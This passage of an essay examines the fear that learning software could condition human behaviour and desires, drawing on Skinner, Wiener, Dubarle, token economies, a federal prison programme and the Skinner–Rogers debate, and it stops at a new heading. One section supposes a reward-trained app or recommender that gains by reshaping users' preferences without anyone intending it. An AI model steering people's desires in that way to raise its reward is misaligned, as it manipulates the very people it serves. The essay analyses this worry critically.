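# Machines that condition people: the worry about automated control of human behaviour and desire

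## What the worry is, from its weakest form to its strongest

Many systems now teach, nudge or reward people, including tutoring programs, shopping sites, social media feeds and chatbots. One old worry is that such systems could gradually change what people do and want, until a population is peaceful and content but no longer free. The worry draws on two lines of research from the mid-twentieth century. The psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) studied how rewards change behaviour in laboratory animals and people, and later defended the deliberate control of human behaviour. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By the end of 1948, one of his first reviewers had described a machine that might govern a country.

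The weakest form of the worry is that governments will misuse computers. The strongest is that software could reshape what most of humanity wants, without anyone intending it or objecting afterwards. Evidence for the weak form is easy to mistake for evidence for the strong one.

### How rewards change behaviour

Suppose a father wants his daughter to practise the piano. She likes it when he comes in and listens, so he starts coming in whenever she plays, and over some weeks she plays more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning, which means changing how often someone does something by changing what follows it. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Operant Conditioning* explains that Skinner coined "operant" for active behaviour that affects the surroundings and so has consequences. The father's listening is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the act it follows more frequent. If his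 presence made her play less, it would not be a reinforcer for her, even if he meant it kindly.

At first she may not go near the piano, which leaves him nothing to reward. He can get round this by shaping, which means rewarding small steps towards the behaviour he wants. He comes in when she sits down on the bench. Once she does that often, he comes in only when she touches the keys, later only for a whole piece, and finally only for half an hour's work. In Skinner's laboratory example, a pigeon learned to peck a spot. The trainer first rewards any movement towards the spot and then grows more selective, according to SuperSummary's *Science and Human Behavior*, a study guide to Skinner's 1953 textbook. Skinner likened the process to a sculptor working clay. The finished behaviour looks new, but each step differs only slightly from what the learner was already doing.

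The father cannot come in every time. The rule for which acts he rewards is called a reinforcement schedule. The schedule is fixed if he comes in after every fifth piece, and variable if he comes in after one piece in five on average and she cannot tell which. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), Skinner described how such schedules affect pigeons pecking a disc for grain. Birds that received grain after a fixed number of pecks worked fast and usually paused just after each reward. He pointed out that piecework pay follows the same rule, and that employers like it although the pace it produces can be dangerous. When the birds were instead rewarded for the first peck after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, they pecked little at the beginning of each interval and sped up towards the end. Skinner called rewards that come after a variable number of acts the heart of all gambling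 devices. The confirmed gambler plays at a very high rate for a slight return, and Skinner added that animals, too, will keep going at a net loss.

If the father stops coming in altogether, the playing will probably fade. This fading is called extinction, and its speed depends on the earlier schedule of rewards. Acts rewarded only now and then continue for much longer than acts rewarded every time. A pigeon in Skinner's laboratory was used to pecking 900 times for each helping of grain. When the experimenters disconnected the food, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, which is more than four pecks a second. Skinner also reported recording extinction curves six years after long training on a variable schedule.

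Unlike the pigeon, the girl may come to like the music and go on playing for a reason that has little to do with her father's visits. Her preference has then changed. A preference is what a person wants, as distinct from what the person does on one occasion. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, largely dismissed this distinction. He held that a person wants something if he acts to get it when the occasion arises, and that the accompanying feeling explains nothing. Most people who worry about automated control need the distinction, because they fear a change in desires and the pecking experiments measure only acts.

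### Five kinds of influence

The father can get his daughter to practise with rewards or in other ways. We can usefully ask whether each method works through her own reasoning, and whether she can see that someone is influencing her.

| What the father does | Does her own reasoning do the work? | Can she see the influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching: he shows her how scales make a hard passage easier | Yes; she can try it at the keyboard | Yes |
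| Persuading: he gives her reasons to practise | Yes; she can weigh them and say no | Yes |
| Nudging: he leaves the piano open with her favourite piece on the stand | Partly, or not at all | If she thinks to look |
| Conditioning: he listens only when she plays | No; the consequence does the work | She sees the reward, perhaps not the purpose |
| Coercing: no supper until she has practised | Yes, but he has left her one sensible option | Yes |

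Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, observe that coercion and persuasion are both done openly, though morally they are near opposites. People who are coerced usually know it and can resent it. The paper reserves the word manipulation for hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, also locates manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Critics of the covertness test object that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, though both are hard to miss. This objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

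Nudges are hard to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, and *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) quotes their definition. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its price much, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. This covers both a nutrition label, which gives shoppers something to think about, and placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria, which works best on people who are not thinking about it. Susser and colleagues regard the label as harmless and the salad placement as plausibly manipulative, though they allow that a good enough result might justify it.

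Conditioning need not be secret. Wages reward work so that the worker will keep working, and the worker has normally agreed to this. The girl at the piano sees her father come in, but she may not realise that he does so to make her play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Radim Belohrad thinks that a hidden intention of this kind is enough for manipulation, even when the influence itself is in plain sight. The same entry lists conditioning with hypnosis and subliminal advertising as methods that would clearly bypass a person's reasoning if they worked as well as people imagine, but it describes their effectiveness as "almost certainly wildly exaggerated" in the popular imagination and sometimes in the philosophical one.

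Both accounts require somebody with an intention. If software changed people's desires without anyone meaning it to, this would not be manipulation on either account, even if it was wrong in other ways.

### When the source of rewards is itself a learner

Reinforcement learning trains software by having it try actions and repeat those that raise a numerical reward. The programmer chooses the reward, such as points in a game, rather than specifying what to do in each situation. The software begins by acting more or less at random. After each action, it uses the reward to adjust its estimates of how much each action brings in each situation, so that actions that scored well become more likely. It still tries other actions occasionally, in case one is better. The programmer also decides how much later rewards count. A myopic system chooses each action for its immediate reward and ignores later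 effects, while other systems will accept a low reward now for a higher total over many steps. The name comes from the psychology of conditioning, in which consequences select an animal's behaviour in much the same way.

A practice app could take the father's place. It chooses when to praise the girl, when to show her a gold star and which piece to offer next, and its reward is the number of minutes she stays at the keyboard. The app learns from whether she stays or leaves, and she learns from its stars and praise, so each is conditioning the other. This was already true of the father, who was learning from her which pieces brought him a smile. Skinner made the same remark about his laboratory, where the apparatus controls the pigeon but "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon" (*Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8*, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022).

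But the two sides of this exchange can be very unequal. The girl uses one app for a few months, with other things on her mind, while the app may have millions of pupils and can compare how each kind of praise affected them. Susser and colleagues contrast digital interfaces with older advertising. A billboard stays in place until someone drives past, whereas a digital interface changes in real time to suit the particular person using it and keeps collecting information about them. The app's ability to learn from people's responses drives the worry because no one then needs to understand human psychology, since trial and error on enough people might reveal what works.

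### The governing machine of 1948

The idea that calculation could replace force in ruling people appeared in the press almost as soon as the computer did. On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* published a review of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, then two months old, by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic who later became a dean of philosophy in Paris (Futuribles, *DUBARLE Dominique*). The headline described a step "towards the machine for governing" (*machine à gouverner*), and a line beneath it raised the question of whether the mechanical manipulation of human reactions would one day create "le meilleur des mondes", the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that hardly any machines worthy of being called computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France.

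Dubarle argued first that a machine could collect figures on production and markets and use them, along with average human psychology, to predict how a situation would most probably develop. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but he did not think this ruled out such a machine, because the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already worked with probabilities. He then drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games to compare governing to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player on every front. By playing well, and without violence, it could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and co-operation with its plan.

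Apart from the volume of information, the obstacle was that people react. The rules of the human game shift, sometimes very fast, as the players respond to each result. Dubarle's example was the Gallup poll's recent trouble over President Truman's election. He thought prediction could be stable under only two conditions. Either the mass of players is too unaware to respond, in which case skilled players can exploit them and may even organise a way of paralysing their consciousness, or the players have enough good will to leave their decisions to a privileged few. (Wiener's English version gives the first condition as "ignorance". Dubarle's own word, in the French text reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), is *inconscience*, which is closer to not noticing.) He feared a world state that would commit deliberate injustice to keep the masses statistically happy, "a world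 worse than hell for every clear mind".

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted the passage at length in chapter X and answered it. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, since it could not show a thousandth part of the independent, purposive behaviour of a human being. He feared instead that one person or a bloc of people might use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also govern without the machines, using techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if someone had conceived them mechanically. He thought that groups of men on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something of the sort by using game theory to make policy. In his view, human variety had protected people so far. No machine could yet take account of the range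 of things human beings might do, and a machine could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing.

That safeguard holds against a machine that cannot change people, but it may not hold against one that can, because people with simpler habits would be easier to predict. Dubarle came close to this idea when he described skilled players who dull the awareness of the rest, but his players did so intentionally. Wiener came close by considering machines that act in ways nobody intended. Before he turned to Dubarle, he remarked that a chess machine that can learn might turn without notice into a machine for a quite different task if its builders had not fixed the rules of chess in it. Near the end of the chapter, he added that a machine that can learn is in no way obliged to decide as we would have.

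### Four forms of the worry

Wiener's answer, that rulers use machines to control their subjects, is the weakest form of the worry. Humans set the aims and are to blame. Such control can be mild, as in Skinner's example of a state lottery, which may raise as much money as a tax. Heavy taxes make people move away or vote the government out. A lottery, which pays out on a variable schedule, has neither effect, and the only people who object are those who oppose gambling and seldom gamble. Skinner used the word "countercontrol" for what people do to resist or influence their controllers, and a ruler with good data might learn which measures provoke the least of it.

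A second version of the worry does not require a ruler, because firms can form habits in their customers as a by-product of trying to sell to them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained in 1958 that advertising manipulates consumer desire, and compared its target to a man assailed by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which Susser and colleagues discuss, extends the complaint to data-driven firms and calls what they do "behavior modification". Susser and colleagues also recount a 2017 newspaper report that, according to internal documents, Facebook could detect from posts and activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertisements. People have long disagreed about how much power sellers have. The Stanford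 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do.

The worry becomes stronger, and more peculiar to software, when a learning system comes to change people because its objective rewards doing so. The practice app is rewarded for minutes at the keyboard. It can raise that number by finding pieces the girl already enjoys, or by turning her into someone who cannot leave a row of gold stars incomplete. Unless the designer has added something to tell the two apart, training favours whichever brings more minutes. An induced preference shift is a change in someone's preferences that would not have happened without the system's influence. Nobody at the firm needs to want the shift or even know about it, which distinguishes this worry from the complaint about advertisers. The computer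 scientist Stuart Russell has made a claim of this kind about recommenders, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next.

The strongest form, which adds scale and acceptance, is that learning systems could change what most people want, without anyone intending it, until people approve of the change and do not reverse it. Approval here means endorsement, or approving of one's own desires on reflection. Endorsement is ordinarily a reason to leave people alone, but here it is part of the problem, because people judge the change by desires that it has altered. Skinner quoted Rousseau's advice to teachers on this point: "There is no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom". Rousseau had a benevolent tutor in mind, but in the strongest form of the worry nobody is directing the change.

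It also falls between two kinds of manipulation that philosophers usually keep apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates ordinary manipulation, such as flattery or peer pressure, from global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brainwashing or neurological engineering. The entry adds that few people have explored how the two are connected. Each step in a long course of shaping would be ordinary manipulation, but the cumulative result might look global.

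For the strongest form to be true, five premises must hold together:

1. Incentive: the system gains by changing people, because changed people bring it more reward than unchanged people would.
2. Means: the rewards, suggestions and other influences at the system's disposal are capable of changing what people want.
3. Practice: systems already in use do change people in this way.
4. Persistence: the changes last, and they add up over time.
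5. Lack of correction: the people who have changed do not undo the changes, either one by one or through their institutions.

The weaker forms of the worry need fewer or weaker premises. A ruler who controls his subjects by machine has his own motive, so this form doesn't need the incentive premise. He may also stay in power for decades even if every effect would fade within a month of his switching the machine off. An advertiser needs a habit to last only as long as the product does. The strongest form fails if any one of its premises is false. Later sections test these premises against the historical record, philosophical argument, formal models, experiments of different lengths and records of real use.

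## The historical record: conditioning in classrooms, hospitals and prisons

From the 1950s to the 1970s, psychologists in American schools, mental hospitals and prisons deliberately conditioned people and recorded the results. In some of these places, staff decided when people ate, worked, washed and left their rooms, far more control than any app has. If rewards could not change people there, the means premise would be hard to defend. Some researchers also followed people after the rewards stopped, and their findings help show whether the effects last.

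### Classrooms

Skinner began working on classroom teaching after he visited his daughter's arithmetic class in 1953 and saw that one teacher could not respond to every child's answers right away. His teaching machine showed a short question in a window. The pupil wrote an answer on a strip of paper and moved a lever, which revealed the correct answer and slid the pupil's own under a transparent cover, where the pupil could compare the two but no longer change anything. Each question asked for only a little more than the one before, so pupils were right most of the time, and Skinner relied on that success to reinforce their answers. This was shaping with steps written in advance, which every pupil took in the same order.

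Publishers soon printed such sequences as books, which needed no machine, and teachers called the method programmed instruction. It boomed in schools around 1960 but had largely gone out of fashion there by about 1970. Good sequences took a long time to write, and many pupils found them tedious. James Holland, who had written a programmed textbook with Skinner, said in *Political Implications of Applying Behavioral Psychology* (1972) that the army and industry had been the heaviest users.

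Reviewers later pooled the studies that compared programmed instruction with ordinary teaching. In secondary schools, Kulik, Schwalb and Kulik (1982) found practically no difference in examination results or in how pupils felt about the subject across 48 studies. Kulik, Cohen and Ebeling (1980) had found a modest gain in college courses of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above roughly 60 per cent of the class. Because ordinary teachers also praise and correct, these comparisons show that a device that reinforced every answer had little advantage over a person who did so occasionally, not that reinforcement is useless.

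Rewards for conduct seem to have done better. In a classroom token economy, pupils earn tokens for acts such as finishing their work and later exchange them for treats or privileges. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on reward learning and autism, meta-analyses report large effects in both ordinary and special classrooms. But one evaluation found the studies' methods too weak to classify token economies as a best practice, and only 18 of 96 published articles described the procedure fully enough for others to repeat it.

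Holland's complaint was instead about whom the rewards served. One psychologist had offered kindergarten children about to enter conventional schools "survival training", which taught them to line up, sit quietly and not talk. Holland thought this looked more like capitulation than survival, since the children had learned to do what the school wanted.

### Hospital wards

The token economy began on a ward for long-term psychotic patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin observed what patients often did when free to do it, and used those activities as rewards. Patients earned tokens by doing things that helped them to function in the hospital, then exchanged the tokens for the activities. Attendants could hand over a token at once, which bridged the delay between the act and the reward. The behaviours that earned tokens were defined exactly enough for ordinary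 ward attendants to run the system.

Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, used a reversal design to test whether the tokens were responsible for the change in behaviour. In this design, the experimenter rewards an act for a while, stops, and then starts again. If the act becomes rarer and then recovers in step with the rewards, a new drug or a friendlier nurse is unlikely to be the cause. In six experiments, the rewarded behaviour fell considerably when the reinforcement stopped and rose immediately when it resumed.

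This is good evidence for the means premise, at least for acts. It is also evidence against persistence, which is almost unavoidable with this design, because a reversal experiment succeeds only if the behaviour fades when the tokens stop. If Ayllon and Azrin's patients had carried on without tokens, the therapy would have worked better, but the experiment would have been weaker evidence that the tokens controlled their behaviour.

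In an earlier study, *Reinforcement and instructions with mental patients*, Ayllon and Azrin (1964) tried to strengthen one socially desirable habit. Instructions had no lasting effect without rewards, and rewards were not effective until someone told the patients what the rewards were for. Even among people with severe mental illness, then, conditioning depended partly on understanding the arrangement, which complicates the idea that rewards work without people's knowledge. One small study cannot settle whether people always need to know, but it suggests that experimenters should be cautious about applying results from pigeons, which need no such explanation, to people.

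Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz ran the best-known controlled comparison and published it in 1977 as *Psychosocial Treatment of Chronic Mental Patients*. They began with three matched groups of 28 severely disabled long-stay patients. One group lived under a token economy with extensive structured teaching, another lived in a "therapeutic community" where staff relied on group meetings and shared expectations, and the third received ordinary state hospital care. Over several years, and counting patients who joined later to fill empty places, more than 90 per cent of those in the token programme left hospital and stayed out for at least 90 days, compared with about 70 per cent in the therapeutic community and under half in ordinary care.

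The same staff worked in both of the new programmes, so extra attention does not explain the gap between them. The teaching might explain some of it. Most of the patients who left also went to supervised homes, where other people still arranged much of their day. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the historical record that effects can last after patients leave the ward. The patients regained abilities such as washing and holding a conversation, which bring rewards that help sustain them, unlike habits that benefit only the institution.

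Holland suspected that many ward programmes rewarded habits of that sort. Making beds and keeping the place neat may be good for patients, but he thought these tasks more clearly reflected what the nurses wanted. According to *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia*, a set of American treatment recommendations nonetheless endorses token economies for long-term residential care, in settings where patients have basic amenities and staff avoid punishment.

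### START, a prison programme with eight levels

The US Bureau of Prisons opened START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training) in September 1972 at its medical centre for prisoners in Springfield, Missouri. The programme was for men held in long-term segregation at other federal prisons. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing, the Bureau's director, Norman Carlson, said that the participants had an average of 21 disciplinary reports and had spent about half their imprisonment in segregation (*Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*, 1974). Six had received further sentences for murders committed in prison. None of the participants had volunteered, and the Bureau transferred them without a hearing.

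*Behavior Modification Programs*, a 1975 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes the system. A new arrival spent a week at an orientation level, with two showers and two hours of exercise a week. If he then agreed to take part, he began working his way up through eight levels. Every day the staff marked him "acceptable" or "unacceptable" in twelve areas, from hygiene to work. Level I required 20 good days, rising to 30 at Level VII, where 20 of the last 25 had to be consecutive. As he advanced, his pay in the unit's brush factory rose from 21 to 31 cents an hour and his monthly limit at the prison shop from $5 to $35. By the top level he could shower daily and was eligible for transfer to an ordinary prison. The program took eight or nine months if all went well.

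Many of the privileges the men could earn were ones that prisoners elsewhere already had. At the orientation level a man could read a Bible and his hometown newspaper, but not *Ebony*, Marxist writings or materials from the centre's own education department. Such things could work as rewards only if the men first went without them. Holland found a brutal version of this reasoning in a 1967 proposal for counterinsurgency research in Thailand, which said that food could reward villagers for their services, and that if this reward was too weak, it "can probably be strengthened by burning the crops".

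Some of the prisoners resisted. The unit had too little room to house the levels separately, so men at the bottom shouted abuse at men near the top and urged them to fight the programme, and the men near the top often reacted. Skinner called this kind of resistance countercontrol. When the auditors visited, one of the four men in the unit was refusing to take part at all, and so spent nearly the whole week in his cell. Refusing for a year would get him transferred out.

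Carlson put the number of men who went through START at 19, while the auditors listed 23. By the auditors' list, seven men finished the course, and the staff counted as graduates three more who were on the upper levels when the programme closed. Another seven resisted: the staff removed five as disruptive, one left after a hostage incident, and one was still refusing at the end. By August 1974 four of the ten graduates were back in long-term segregation, though two of them had stayed out of it for six months. Carlson pointed out that most of the men the Bureau had considered and rejected were still in segregation. But the Bureau had chosen whom to admit, and GAO noted that it had set up no control group. The numbers are too small to show that START worked, and they do not show that its technique was irresistible.

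The prisoners challenged their transfers in court, some of them at first without a lawyer. The Bureau closed START on 1 March 1974, before the court ruled. It said that too few men met the criteria, as it had planned for at least 30 at a time and never came close. In *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974), Judge John Oliver of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled that the Bureau must give a prisoner a hearing before transferring him into a programme of this kind. He held that this applied even if the Bureau called the programme treatment, because the men had to submit to procedures "designed to change his mental attitudes, reactions and processes". But he remarked that a prisoner may have no constitutional right to prevent such experiments. Because START no longer existed, he declined to decide whether the men could withdraw freely or whether the programme was cruel.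 Of the three experts who had reported to him, one broadly approved of START, one did not, and the third liked the design of such programmes but insisted that they should be voluntary.

In the same year a US Senate subcommittee reported that several federal departments were funding or taking part in research on behaviour modification without effective guidelines or review. The practice continued in prisons after START closed. The auditors found that the written policy for a unit at Marion, Illinois, differed little from START's approach, although it avoided the term "behavior modification". In practice the Marion unit had no ladder and few rewards, and the men just had to behave for about a year. For 51 of the 134 men sent there, the only reason on file was a work stoppage. There is little doubt that conditioning of this kind, the weakest form of the worry, took place.

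### Whether rewards change what people want

All these programmes counted people's acts. START aimed only to prepare men for the open population of an ordinary prison, not for life outside. Rudi Clemons, a former prisoner, doubted that anything done inside would last. At a mid-1970s conference on behaviour control, described in a report for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, he said that time starts again for a prisoner on his release, and that he then finds the same job market and the same lack of opportunity as before. Skinner's own theory supports this reasoning, since he held that behaviour depends on its present consequences.

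To test whether rewards change what people want, psychologists reward people for doing something enjoyable, take the reward away, and then see what they choose to do when left alone with several options. In an experiment by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), some nursery school children drew pictures to win a certificate. A week or two later, they spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had expected no prize. The reward seemed to have made drawing less attractive.

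Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments of this general kind. When people expected a tangible reward, such as money or a prize, they later chose to spend less time on an interesting activity. The reduction was between a quarter and two-fifths of a standard deviation, depending on what the reward was for. Praise increased the time by about a third of a standard deviation, though the effect was weaker in children. Unexpected rewards did not reduce it.

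Cameron and Pierce (1994) had come to nearly the opposite view after pooling 96 experiments. They found no general loss of interest, and thought that harm occurred only when people expected a tangible reward merely for doing the task. Deci and colleagues replied that combining dull tasks with interesting ones had hidden the damage, since people have no interest in a dull task to lose. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then separated the two and found that rewards reduced interest in interesting tasks under some conditions and could raise it in dull ones.

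The two camps therefore disagree less about the data than about how far to generalise. For the worry about automated control, the direction of the effect matters more than its average size. Expected prizes tend to make people want an enjoyable activity less, so an app that rewards a girl with gold stars might get her to play the piano today but weaken her liking for it. Praise tends not to have this effect, and software can produce unlimited amounts of it. But most of these experiments measured changes in interest soon after a brief reward, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of praise.

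### After the payments stop

Drug treatment provides longer-term evidence, because clinics often test patients again months later. In contingency management, a clinic gives patients vouchers or prizes for meeting a goal, usually confirmed by a urine test. The effects during treatment are substantial. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a systematic review, found significant effects on abstinence from stimulants in 18 of 22 studies. On average, about three-quarters of the patients on contingency management did better than the typical patient in the control group. This is impressive because stimulants are themselves powerful reinforcers.

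The benefit shrinks once the vouchers end. Ginley and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 trials that tested patients for drugs after treatment, typically about six months later. The odds of abstinence were roughly 1.2 times as high after contingency management as after other treatments, and the margin of error nearly included no difference. For cannabis, another systematic review, *Effectiveness and safety of psychosocial interventions for the treatment of cannabis use*, compared counselling plus rewards for abstinence with the same counselling plus rewards for attendance. Rewarding abstinence may also keep its advantage for six months or more after treatment, though few studies have followed patients for that long.

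The effect may weaken even while the rewards continue. *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites a meta-analysis in which shorter treatments had larger effects. This evidence is only suggestive, because clinics may give longer treatments to harder cases.

None of this rules out lasting change. A patient who stays off cocaine for three months may find a job or repair a marriage, and these can then reward abstinence in place of the vouchers. But most patients entered treatment with some wish to stop, so even lasting success would be poor evidence that payments can give people a desire they never had.

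### People who can leave

Holland saw that the strictest programmes were all in classrooms, wards and cell blocks because somebody has to check whether each person has earned the reward, which nobody can do in a large population. START needed one officer for every two prisoners. Holland expected computers to remove this limit, because linked records of purchases, travel, credit and library loans would let the authorities track far more people. He cited a 1964 Rand Corporation survey in which most of the weapons experts went further, predicting that control of mass populations would be a working weapon by 1980. That did not happen, but Holland's point about record-keeping still holds, since software now records every tap and pause without any officers.

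Besides observing people, the institutions controlled their access to rewards. A prisoner in START could not go elsewhere for a shower, and a patient at Anna could not get what the tokens bought from anyone else. Somebody who tires of an app can put down the phone. The large effects on the wards therefore probably overstate what the same rewards would do to people at liberty. They support the means premise only for captive populations, and mostly for acts rather than desires.

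In another respect, the old programmes may understate what software can do. Skinner's machine gave every pupil the same questions, and START put every prisoner through the same sequence of levels. When a prisoner did not respond, the staff could wait, demote him or send him away. A learning system could try something else within the hour. No programme of the 1960s or 1970s tested rewards that adapt in this way, so the old results cannot settle the means premise for such systems. They are a better guide to whether effects persist after the rewards stop. Most of the effects shrank at that point, but an app could keep giving rewards indefinitely.

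## Philosophical arguments: whether control is unavoidable and who would hold it

A patient who left the ward at Anna State Hospital went back to wages, fines, praise and blame. Skinner thought that these controlled people too, only less skilfully than the ward did. If he was right, one can object to who designs automated control and for what purpose, but not simply to the fact that it is control.

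### The argument that control is unavoidable

Skinner, in *Walden Two*, a novel of 1948, first made his case as fiction. He made it again in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), which spent eighteen weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The argument has five steps:

1. What people do depends on their genes and on the consequences that followed their acts in the past. No inner self stands outside these causes and chooses.
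2. Consequences follow acts whether or not anyone plans them. Skinner's example, in Time's *Skinner's Utopia* (1971), was a mother who goes to her baby only when he yells, and so rewards him for yelling without meaning to.
3. If well-meaning people refuse to plan the consequences, they leave control to accident and to people with fewer scruples, most of whom rely on threats and punishment.
4. Punishment works poorly. It mainly teaches people how to dodge the punishment, and it provokes countercontrol. Rewards do neither.
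5. Nobody can therefore choose between control and freedom. People can choose only between good control and bad.

The argument's weak point is the word "control". In *A Dialogue on Education and Control* (Rogers and Skinner, 1976), a recording of a 1962 debate with the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, Skinner used it for anything that helps determine what a person does, even if the person doesn't know about it or it doesn't always work. Control in that sense is unavoidable, but it includes a friend's advice. The fifth step depends on a stronger claim, that one planned system of rewards is no more dangerous than the scattered influences it would replace. Someone with an employer, a church, a union and a family can often use one of them to resist another, which a prisoner in START could not do. The argument therefore shows that some influence is always present, but not how much of it any one person,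 firm or program should hold.

Skinner knew that rulers could misuse rewards. He thought that because rewards provoke so little revolt, the feeling of freedom stops being a reliable guide once rulers use them. The real threat, in his view, was "a system of slavery so well designed that it does not breed revolt". He pointed out that American judges had already faced this problem in the 1930s, when the government paid farmers to grow less because the constitution did not let it force them to. The Supreme Court at first held that a power to grant or withhold unlimited benefits is a power to coerce. It later reversed its position because the law could hardly function if every temptation counted as coercion.

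Skinner's safeguard was that controllers should belong to the group they control, according to *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, a hostile review by the linguist Noam Chomsky (1971). When people asked who the controllers would be, Skinner replied in *Cumulative Record* that they should ask what conditions lead people to act like tyrants. This is a sensible question about human rulers. But Skinner's sign of misuse was that the rewards cause harm later, which is hard to recognise if the people harmed have stopped minding.

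### A community whose members feel free

In *Walden Two*, T. E. Frazier shows the community he founded to visitors, including Burris, a professor of psychology, and the sceptical Castle. The members own the land and buildings in common, women and men are equals, and a small group of Planners and Managers runs everything else.

The community finishes a child's ethical training by the age of six. At three or four, each child gets a lollipop dipped in powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later in the day only if it is untouched. The teachers have the children hide the lollipops, notice that they feel better, and then play a game. When the teachers repeat the lesson a day or so later, the children run to put the lollipops in their lockers. In another lesson, children come home tired and hungry from a long walk and must stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls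 of soup. At first they may joke or sing, but later they must wait in silence. Later still, the teachers toss a coin to decide which half of the group eats and which half stands for another five minutes, so that any resentment is directed at luck rather than at the other children. Frazier compares this training to immunisation, with annoyances given in measured doses, and insists that the teachers never punish anyone.

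According to Skinner's theory, people feel unfree when threats drive them, so the adults in Walden Two feel free because they face hardly any threats. They do as they like, but their training has already influenced what they like and even which emotions they have. Frazier calls the result self-control, but tells his visitors that "the control always rests in the last analysis in the hands of society". When Castle asks Mrs Nash, a member who was twelve when the community began, whether the children who miss a picnic are jealous, she doesn't understand what he means. Frazier takes her puzzlement as proof of success. It also illustrates the lack of correction that the strongest form of the worry requires, since someone who barely remembers envy is unlikely to try to bring it back. It is less clear whether she has lost anything worth having.

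A novel is not evidence that such training would work. Burris suspects that Frazier has not tested most of his methods, could not have done so in ten years, and is working on faith. Two Stanford psychologists told Time that they doubted that control on this scale was possible. Albert Bandura pointed to the many American prisoners of war whom the North Koreans had failed to brainwash, and Ernest Hilgard thought that too many bright people would never go along. Both objections apply better to adults, who already have convictions, than to Frazier's three-year-olds.

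### Who chooses the goals

Rogers raised a different objection in his debate with Skinner at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Chicago in September 1956. Dooley describes the exchange in *Kuhn and Psychology*. Rogers accepted that psychologists could control behaviour, but denied that their science could determine what they should aim for. Engineers can work out how to build a bridge, but studying metals doesn't settle whether they should build it. Similarly, experiments can compare methods of control, but they don't show that control is a good policy.

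Skinner did not accept this limit. In 1962 he said that he knew of no special wisdom that takes over where science stops. He thought that cultures come to act for increasingly distant results. People who once hunted for today's meal learn to sow in spring for a harvest in late summer, and governments that rule by brute force give way to ones that make better use of their people and so last longer. His standard was the survival of the culture. Chomsky asked what this could mean, and whether a culture that changes until its members have more rights has survived or died. He also asked whether anyone should want a thousand-year Reich to survive. Rogers has the stronger argument here, because survival is itself a goal that somebody has to choose.

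Rogers also held that people can learn to choose their own goals. He had seen clients become submissive and rigid when the therapist managed them, and open and creative when the therapist refused to. Skinner replied that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's life and never to a "self". He also doubted that Rogers had given up control. Early in the 1962 debate, he told a story about Rogers on a duck hunt, which he admitted might not be true. Rogers and a stranger shot at the same duck and reached it together. Rogers gently observed that the other man felt it was his duck, and then Rogers took it home. Much later, in *Recent Issues*, Skinner was still complaining about therapists who, like Rogers, insist that they exercise no control at all.

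Rogers answered in 1962 that freedom is an inner matter and can exist alongside a complete chain of causes. He cited Viktor Frankl's account of the concentration camps, where prisoners who had lost everything else could still choose their attitude. This may well be true, but it does little to settle the worry, because the citizens of Walden Two could feel just as vividly that they were choosing.

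Rogers made a better argument in *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper for teachers. It describes an experiment by Richard Crutchfield in which people believed that the rest of their group had agreed on a plainly wrong answer. The majority strongly influenced about a third of their responses, though some people gave way on almost every item and others hardly ever did. Those who held out tended to be confident and unconventional. Rogers noticed that they resembled children from democratic homes, students whose teachers had accepted them, and clients who had been through his kind of therapy. So even if every act has a cause, some upbringings may make people harder to manage than others do, and a community can choose which kind to provide.

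Rogers admitted that he was generalising speculatively, and similar personality descriptions are weak evidence about what causes independence. But his distinction does not depend on free will, and psychologists can measure it. A system that left its users better able to resist the next attempt to steer them would not raise this worry, even if it had influenced them heavily.

### Whether the science supports the claims

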